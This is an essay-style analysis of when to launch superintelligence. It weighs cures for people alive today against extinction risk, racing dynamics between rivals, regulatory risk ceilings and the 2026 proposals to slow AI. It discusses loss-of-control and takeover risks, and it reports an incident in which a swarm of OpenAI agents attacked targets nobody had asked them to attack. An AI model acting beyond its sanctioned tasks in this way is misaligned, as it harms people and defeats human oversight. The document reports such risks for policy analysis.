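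Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year, to lower the risk. Over ten years, this would cost about $8,600 per person, which would be worth paying if it lowered the risk by at least about 0.09 percentage points. Under the baseline assumptions, it would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.03 points, which is too little to justify the cost, but would lower a 5% risk by about 0.17 points, nearly twice what is needed.

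Smaller sums are easier to justify. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, defends a $100 billion investment and raises the idea of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. For a country of 340 million people, $100 billion would be worth spending if it reduced the risk of everyone's death by one part in 34,000. But the research would have to make a launch safer, and nobody has measured how much safety an extra billion dollars would buy.

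## How does the answer change when future generations count?

The launch dates in the previous section are best for people alive today. The impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later, whose lives a catastrophe would prevent. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* concludes that counting those lives makes avoiding catastrophe more important than speed, even though moving faster would start a larger and happier civilisation sooner.

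### A percentage point against ten million years

Each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster prevents at least 10^23 possible lives, by the estimate given earlier. Bostrom converts this to more than ten trillion lives per second of delay, without counting simulated people. Bringing settlement forward by one second would apparently do more good than almost any charity.

But a delay removes only a small part of the future, while extinction removes all of it. Suppose humanity could flourish for T years of equal value. A delay of d years loses d/T of the total value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about a hundredth of the total, so it is worth any delay shorter than about T/100.

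| How long humanity could last | Longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one point |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 million years, a typical lifespan for a species | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years, roughly how long the Earth will stay habitable | 10 million years |

Bostrom's own figure is more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. The number of people alive at any one time cancels out of the calculation, so the result is the same whether people fill a galaxy or stay on Earth. The argument needs only a long, finite future, not infinite value or even a small chance of it.

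This argument for delay depends on later years continuing to add value. If value reached a ceiling after 10,000 years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify only a century of delay, however long humanity lasted. Discounting has a similar effect. At 1% a year, an endless future counts as only 100 years, so the same reduction in risk would justify about one year of delay. Bostrom says his conclusion still holds with some discounting, but only at a very low rate.

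For utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing, Bostrom reduces the argument to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" An existential risk threatens extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

### Moving history forward by a year

Many people favour faster progress because past progress has made lives longer and richer, and they expect this to continue. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord examines the long-run value of speeding up progress. He plots the value of human life at each moment as a curve over time, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If every kind of progress happened a year sooner, the whole curve would shift a year to the left.

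The value of speeding up progress by a year depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year sooner. Suppose value starts at 1 unit a year and climbs steadily to 10 units a year after 1,000 years, when humanity dies out. If an asteroid kills everyone on a fixed date, the speedup replaces a year at today's level with one at the final level, for a gain of about 9 units. If humanity dies out because of something it invents, the invention also arrives a year sooner, so people lose a year at today's level without gaining one at the final level, a loss of about 1 unit. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps improving, which gets you to the best songs sooner but means you hear one song fewer.

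*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives the general formulas. If v₀ is the value of a year now, v_end is the value of a year at the end, and t is the number of years gained, the shift is worth about (v_end − v₀) × t when the end date is fixed, and −v₀ × t when the end date moves too. Neither formula contains the length of the future. In the example, cutting the immediate extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 55 units, because the whole future is worth 5,500. If the future were a thousand times as long, with the same starting and final levels, the cut would be worth 55,000 units, but the one-year shift would still be worth 9 at most.

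The effect of a permanent speed-up, by contrast, would grow with the length of the future. If progress ran 1% faster for ever, people would be ten years ahead after a thousand years. But Ord doubts that many events speed up progress permanently. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever invented it first probably only brought it forward. The same may be true of superintelligence. If someone else would build it five years later, launching it now shifts history by five years at most.

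Ord argues that the usual case for faster progress depends on whether humanity's inventions will end humanity, a question its proponents rarely mention. He doesn't claim that they will, or that progress is bad. Economists can overlook the problem because they often assume an endless future, in which every year brought forward is followed by another. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays each investor with the next one's money.

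A defender of speed could appeal to pure time preference, which makes getting good things earlier valuable even if people get less in total. Ord finds this troubling because the argument would justify progress only by giving little weight to the people who lose from it.

### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

In Ord's simplest model, faster progress brings the final catastrophe forward along with everything else, but it might also make a catastrophe less likely. Aschenbrenner (2020) argues that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Growth would raise the danger at first and lower it later.

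The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of risk. State risk comes from the technology people already have and builds up for as long as they have it. Existing nuclear weapons, for example, could cause a catastrophe this year or next. Transition risk comes from each new advance, such as switching on a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Faster progress reduces state risk by shortening the dangerous period. If that period lasted 100 years, with a yearly risk of 0.2%, humanity would have about an 82% chance of surviving it. Doubling the pace would shorten it to 50 years and raise the chance to 90%. The yearly risk might rise during the acceleration, because people would reach the most dangerous technology sooner, but they would also get past it sooner.

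In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) prove a general version of this. Suppose risk depends only on the level of technology. If risk never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain no matter how fast technology advances. If it does fall far enough, faster progress always improves the chance of survival. Stopping progress is the worst choice, because any constant yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Even returning to the technology of 1924, which may have been much safer, would only mean repeating the nuclear standoffs of the past century.

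Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the risk should fall because people value safety more as they get richer, as in Jones's models, and so give up more consumption for it. In their model, risk rises while people spend nothing on safety, then falls as they spend more. Economists have described a similar pattern for pollution.

In this model, whether risk falls fast enough depends on the curvature of utility, γ. If γ is above 1, the value of consumption has a ceiling, so people give up enough consumption to leave humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, extra consumption stays so attractive that people never give up enough of it, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

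In their illustration, γ is 1.5 and today's yearly risk is 0.1%, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. A sudden leap that put all technology ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. That gain is small compared with the dangers people usually discuss for superintelligence. If ten years of research would cut the risk of a launch from 10% to 3.5%, skipping that research would lower the chance of survival by far more than the leap would raise it.

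### A safest speed

Speed has a less predictable effect on transition risk. If ten inventions each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6% whether people make them in ten years or a hundred. Stopping after the fifth would avoid about half of that risk. Slowing down would reduce it only if hurried inventions are more dangerous, for example because people have less time to learn from each one before trying the next.

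The next table uses invented figures and, for simplicity, adds the two kinds of risk together. At today's pace, the time spent in danger adds 10 percentage points of risk and new inventions add 5. The risk from inventions rises in proportion to that pace.

| Pace relative to today | Risk from time spent in danger | Risk from new inventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Same | 10 | 5 | 15 |
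| 1.4 times | 7.1 | 7 | 14.1 |
| Double | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Four times | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

The safest pace is slightly faster than today's. But if inventions at today's pace carried 40 points of risk instead of 5, the safest pace would be half today's.

The newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* gives more attention to this balance. In its December 2025 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage from the paper quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business blog 2PM, this rate may be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. A positive rate can still be lower than today's, so this result doesn't by itself justify speeding up, though 2PM treats the paper as a reason to do so. In the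 Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and Australian politician Andrew Leigh summarises the January 2026 version more cautiously, saying that faster growth can raise or lower the risk depending on how it affects protection.

The result for state risk also requires every relevant technology to speed up together, including the protective ones, so it doesn't cover speeding up AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. If the technology outpaces the safety measures, catastrophe becomes certain in a future that humanity might otherwise have survived. Laws and institutions may well improve on such a schedule, since people can't think or negotiate much faster than they do now.

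Their model also assumes that governments buy a sensible amount of safety. They cite an estimate by Ord that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think it leaves out a lot of relevant spending. In an online discussion of the 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic objected that a country that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich its citizens are. Another reader asked why the paper's graphs cover hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk cover 20 to 100. If superintelligence arrives within a decade, people won't have time to grow rich enough to become careful.

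A more direct argument for launching early is that superintelligence could protect people from other new technologies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls this the strongest reason for hurrying, because synthetic biology might one day let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. But it points out that governments could instead slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, an approach Bostrom named differential technological development. This would allow more time for AI safety research without leaving people exposed to engineered diseases.

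### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumption that humanity will have a long future if it survives the present. Preventing one catastrophe achieves less if another is likely to follow, as in the paradox of doom described earlier. If the risk stayed at 0.2% a year, cutting today's risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about five years, instead of 10 million. That yearly risk comes to about 18% a century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for the coming century.

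Reducing risk therefore has astronomical value only if the time of perils is real and will end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted this assumption without defending it well. Their model is partly an attempt to defend it, but the defence works only for some values of γ and some kinds of government.

Thorstad's point is strongest against someone who is sure that high risk will continue. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger passes and humanity then lasts a billion years. The average length of the future is then about 100 million years, and a percentage point of risk is again worth about a million years of delay. A 10% chance is far too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging. If the chance were one in a billion, the long future would add only about one year to the average, and Thorstad's figure would hardly change.

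### Predicting effects centuries ahead

Nobody can trace the effects of most actions for a century, let alone a million years. Leigh adds that there may be no reliable way to assign probabilities to events such as human extinction, because nobody has records of similar events to calculate them from.

We can predict how human extinction this century would affect every later century, because nobody would be alive. Ord makes this point to explain why the case for reducing existential risk needn't depend on a detailed forecast of the far future. It is much harder to predict whether a new law or a change in moral attitudes would still matter in a thousand years.

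The size of the future makes the decision to pause more important, but it doesn't help us predict whether a pause would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose a pause is 55% likely to lower the risk by one percentage point and 45% likely to raise it by one. On average, it lowers the risk by a tenth of a point, which is worth a million years of delay if humanity could last a billion. If the probabilities were reversed, the pause would do equal harm on average.

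### How good the future is

Future people have more at stake than survival. In Ord's framework, the value of the future is its length multiplied by its average value per year, so doubling the average is worth as much as doubling the length.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the outcome depends on more than whether developers align superintelligence with human goals. They worry that whoever controls an aligned system could seize power, that people could lock in bad values for a very long time, and that conscious digital beings could exist without rights. A superintelligence might help with these problems, but some decisions would come before it was available, and some would be hard to reverse.

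Improving the future may offer more room for gains than making survival more likely. If humanity already has a 90% chance of surviving, removing all the remaining risk would raise the expected value of the future by only 11%. If the future is on course to be a fifth as good as it could be, improving it could multiply its value by five.

When future generations count, the best launch can depend on how good the future would be as well as on whether humanity survives. Suppose a quick launch gives humanity a 95% chance of survival but a future only 20% as good as possible, while a slower one gives a 90% chance and a future 40% as good as possible. The quick launch is better if only survival matters. But multiplying the chance of survival by the quality of the future gives 19% for the quick launch and 36% for the slower one, so the slower launch is better.

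The average could also be negative. Leigh cites an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, and that animal welfare on Earth may already be negative overall. Human survival might then matter partly because people could one day reduce that suffering. But if people spread suffering to other planets instead, a longer future would be worse.

### The same beliefs, two launch dates

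Someone with a person-affecting view can accept this arithmetic but reject its relevance, because on that view people who never exist lose nothing. Our choices affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different launch dates would lead to different future people. Bostrom noted in 2003 that, as a result, hardly anyone in the far future could say that our choice had made her worse off. Leigh, however, finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value.

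Bostrom also noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view could favour speed. If people alive then had even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, those benefits might be large enough to outweigh their other interests, and only fast progress would bring them in time.

The following example uses the same beliefs for both views. An immediate launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by 10% a year. Until the launch, 2.5% of people die each year, and something else has a 0.1% chance each year of wiping out humanity. A successful launch removes that other danger and gives everyone still alive another 1,400 years on average, as in Bostrom's model.

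| Launch date | Expected years of life for someone alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,260 | 90.0% |
| In 10 years | 1,051 | 95.6% |
| In 22 years | 799 | 96.9% |
| In 50 years | 409 | 95.1% |

People alive today do best if the launch happens now, but humanity's chance of survival is highest if it happens in about 22 years. After that, the other dangers add more risk than further research removes. People who agree on every probability can therefore favor dates more than two decades apart, depending on whether they prioritize people alive today or humanity's survival.

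Waiting 22 years would mean the loss of about 3.7 trillion years of life among the 8 billion people alive today. But it would also raise humanity's chance of survival by 6.9 percentage points. If humanity could then last a billion years at its present size, that increase would add about 150,000 times as many years of life in expectation as waiting would lose. So even someone who gave a year of a future person's life a ten-thousandth of the weight of a present person's would wait.

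Far fewer future people would be enough to change the answer. If present and future people count equally, waiting is better if humanity would last more than about 6,700 years at its present size. If Thorstad's constant 0.2% risk continued after the launch, the average future would be too short to make up for what people alive today would lose by waiting, so launching now would be better even counting future people.

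The two views can also agree if the other dangers are serious enough. If those dangers had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each year instead of 0.1%, the launch date with the best chance of survival would be about 16 months away instead of 22 years.

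## What can these sums tell companies and governments that are racing?

The launch dates in the last two sections assume that one decision-maker controls the launch. But several companies in at least two countries are trying to build superintelligence, and a company that waits can't make its rivals wait. A rival that launches successfully takes most of the profit and power, while everyone suffers from a launch that goes wrong, including those who waited.

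### Three thresholds for launching

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to launch artificial general intelligence. Launching costs I, and success brings a prize worth V. The launch has probability x of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses D. In the simplest version the loser of the race gets none of the prize, so launching first is worth (1 − x)V − xD − I and coming second is worth −xD. Since −xD appears in both, it cancels, and each rival would rather be first whenever V is greater than I/(1 − x), however large D is.

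Not launching is worth zero to a lone actor, so it launches only if V is greater than (I + xD)/(1 − x). A planner who counts both sides' losses needs V to be greater than (I + 2xD)/(1 − x). The table gives the smallest prize that justifies a launch in each case, using invented figures of 1 for the launch cost and 20% for the risk.

| Loss to each side (D) | Racer | Lone actor | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
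| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the gap between the racer's threshold and the lone actor's. With D at 100, a rival who expects a prize of 10 will launch, although launching has a negative expected value even for the winner. A worse catastrophe widens the gap but doesn't make racers more careful.

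The same formulas show how the risk that each would accept depends on the prize they believe in. Here D is 100.

| Believed prize (V) | Racer | Lone actor | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 8% | 4% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 83% |

A bigger prize hardly changed the date a single planner would choose, because the planner could wait without losing the prize. In a race, a company or government that waits may lose all of it. If the prize has no upper limit, all three columns approach 100%, much as in Pascal's wager.

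However, V includes only what the winner keeps, so it excludes a cure for ageing that would reach everyone. Such a cure would be a reason for somebody to launch, but not a reason to be first.

### Would the rival really launch?

The racer's threshold rests on the strong assumption that if you don't launch, your rival will, at the same risk. Suppose instead that if you hold back, the rival launches with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. Launching is then better if (1 − x)V − I is greater than (1 − q)xD. With a 20% risk and D at 100, a company that expects a prize of 10 should launch only if it thinks the rival is more than 65% likely to launch. If it expects a prize of 20, that threshold falls to 25%. Exaggerating the prize therefore makes a race more likely, even when neither rival is sure the other will launch.

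*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses made-up scores to show how supporters of racing see the choice. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoff of 4 for racing alone. They argue that racing adds to several dangers the winner would also face, including loss of control, misuse, and a war started to stop the winner. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. Winning also may not bring complete dominance. If racing alone is worth less than the 3 from mutual restraint, restraint becomes the best response to restraint, and each side mainly needs assurance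 that the other will hold back. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and think diplomacy or deterrence can change the opponent's behavior.

Their argument is strongest before either side has a system ready to launch. Tan draws a similar distinction about a 2025 RAND study, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The study is about whether to start racing, whereas the rivals Tan considers are already racing.

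A company's belief that it is more careful than its rivals can make the race worse. Suppose it thinks its launch carries a 20% risk and its rival's 25%. With D at 100, going first lowers the expected loss by 5, so the company would launch even for a prize of zero, and a worse catastrophe would make it more eager to do so. Tan cites the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as reasoning this way. Dario Amodei rejects that description of Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), saying that its "Race to the Top" means setting an example that other companies copy, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company at the front pulls others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices.

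### Making it pay to wait

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One alternative is to require a company to deposit money, which it loses if it launches without a safety certificate. In Tan's formula, the deposit must be at least 2D to raise a racer's threshold to the planner's. Nobody could deposit twice the cost of human extinction, so Tan recommends the method mainly for smaller disasters, though any deposit would help. In the formula, the company loses the deposit only if the launch fails, but in Tan's description it loses the deposit for any uncertified launch. Under that stricter rule, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as one of 200 in the example with a 20% risk.

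Sharing the prize is the other remedy. If the loser receives a share S, the racer's threshold becomes I/[(1 − 2S)(1 − x)]. In the same example, a quarter share raises the threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5. Reaching the planner's 51.25 requires a share of about 49%. Giving the loser a small share would therefore achieve little when the catastrophe would do very great harm.

Inspections help in the early stages, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time to wait. But Tan warns that near the end they could have the opposite effect, by showing the side that is behind that it must launch at once or lose.

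### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Governments that can't choose the ideal date could set limits instead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly risk of catastrophe and a maximum delay. The delay limit represents pressure from a foreign rival, who would overtake the regulator's country if the pause lasted too long.

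Most of the scenario's main figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The scenario starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% risk that humans permanently lose control. Gan allows 12 months of delay and a total risk of just under 5% a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

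In the policy with the headline results, companies spend the first 12 months using all their computing power for safety research. They then develop AI along the original path, a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and they use the rest for more safety research. Customers receive nothing for 30 months. The policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe and loses 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but all of their value over the first two years.

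A policy can keep both promises only if safety research is fast enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous for the monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work would take at least about 17 of the 30 available months. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises. Gan's policy keeps both from 0.69 upwards, and whether any policy can do so between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question. The 8% figure applies to Gan's policy at 0.69, and the risk falls to 2% at the assumed productivity.

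These results depend heavily on judgement. The AI Futures Project offered its figures of 18 months, 75% and three companies as an example, and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also guessed that careful regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research is. The scenario therefore assumes from the start that a pause is very effective, so the fall from 75% to 8% isn't independent evidence that a pause works. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, that companies obey, and that lessons from early systems still protect people from later ones. If half of those lessons became useless, the policy would need more productive research than the scenario assumes.

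### What can be decided without a common unit

Gan reports lost services and the risk of catastrophe separately and never converts one into the other. A regulator can still rule out promises that no policy could keep, and can reject a policy that is worse on both measures. For example, it could reject a variant that returns to the usual amount of safety research after the first year. At the assumed productivity, that variant loses 4.7% of five-year services and leaves a 9% risk, while a policy with 7.5 months of safety research at the start loses 4.1% and leaves an 8% risk.

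Even someone who cared only about AI services would sometimes choose safety. Suppose a catastrophe ends all those services. The first two years provide only about 7% of the five-year value, so at full speed, with a 75% risk of catastrophe, people can expect less than a third of that value. Under the policy that leaves an 8% risk, they can expect about 80%.

Other choices need only a rough comparison. At the assumed productivity, going from the 4.1% policy to the 13% one cuts the risk from 8% to 2% and lowers expected services by about three percentage points. That is worthwhile if survival, not counting the AI services, is worth more than half as much as five years of those services. Most people could judge that without putting an exact price on their lives.

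Gan's service figures leave out people who would die waiting for a cure, but we can add them using the earlier example in which 2.5% of people die each year. Even at the lower productivity, Gan's policy removes about 94% of the risk at full speed. If that risk is above about 2.7%, a year's delay increases the chance that someone alive today will live to a successful launch, which is the measure used earlier. Delay could therefore be worthwhile even if the estimated risk is much lower than 75%, but not if safety research achieves far less than Gan assumes.

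A conversion becomes unavoidable when the remaining risk is small and each further reduction requires a large sacrifice. Governments would then have to decide how much a long life or a future generation is worth. Of the questions covered in the earlier sections, these had the least agreement.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, followed with four options:

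- Stop improving the most advanced models for a while.
- Require companies to spend a minimum share of computing power on customers (such as 70%) and on published safety research (such as 25%).
- Allow AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- Cap each company's existential risk, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The project called its 1% example enormously high, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. In August it considered a risk cap the best system in principle. By November Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, had argued on the project's blog against relying on safety assessments for now. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors might end up approving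 whatever companies wanted to do. Gan's ceiling has the same problem, because somebody must measure the monthly risk.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then a global agreement. Leaders of other large AI companies soon added their support, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. The incident clearly changed what some leaders said, but their statements didn't bind their rivals. In Tan's model, such warnings don't slow a race unless they lead to new rules.

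In his November essay, Amodei moved on to legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily. It had also put off a training run (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The table gives the AI Futures Project's rough estimates of how long these steps would delay very capable AI. Most come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

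| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months |
| At most 15% of computing power for capabilities research | About a year |

Only the last is close to the 12 months in Gan's scenario, and none is near the nine years that a single planner would wait in the main example for people alive today. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, and so wants an immediate pause in AI research while the two countries negotiate.

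The length of that lead is also disputed. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is that it has nine times as much computing power as China, which it could keep while slowing down. If so, Gan's 12-month limit may be too strict.

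Others want to settle the details first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would probably be a blunder and sees more promise in choosing a speed for AI development, but complains that nobody has defined what that means. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* says the size of the risks is uncertain but supports some preparation.

### Everyone appeals to the benefits

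In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His argument counts the lives that faster development could save. It holds only if faster development doesn't also kill people, and he gives no figure for that risk.

Amodei makes the same appeal in a more personal way. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases. Yet he wants to slow down. He objects to treating AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. The timing models also allow research to lower the risk, but he doesn't estimate how much a year of research would lower it. OpenAI argues that democratic processes, not any one company, should set the pace, but it takes no position on how fast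 that pace should be.

People who want a pause appeal to the benefits too. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group aren't "exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the abundance. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 open letter, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It says that more limited AI tools may still bring great gains in health and prosperity. If those tools delivered most of the cures, a ban would lead to far fewer deaths than Andreessen suggests.

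The British government has proposed a principle that doesn't require putting a price on a life or a cure. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. But unless the principle specifies how small the chance of losing control must be, governments will still have to choose a number when they apply it.

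### What the public wants

Opinion polls suggest that most Americans want AI development to slow down. The polling centre AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most adults think AI is developing too fast. A year earlier the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

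The wording limits what a government can learn from the second result. The 64% includes both people who would wait for proof and people who would never build it. "Proven safe" could mean a 5% risk to one person and one in a billion to another, and the statement doesn't mention cures that people would lose by waiting. These answers support Haggstrom's doubt that a majority would consent to a risky launch, but they don't reveal a cutoff for acceptable risk. To find one, a survey would have to ask people to choose among specific combinations of catastrophe risk, benefit and delay.
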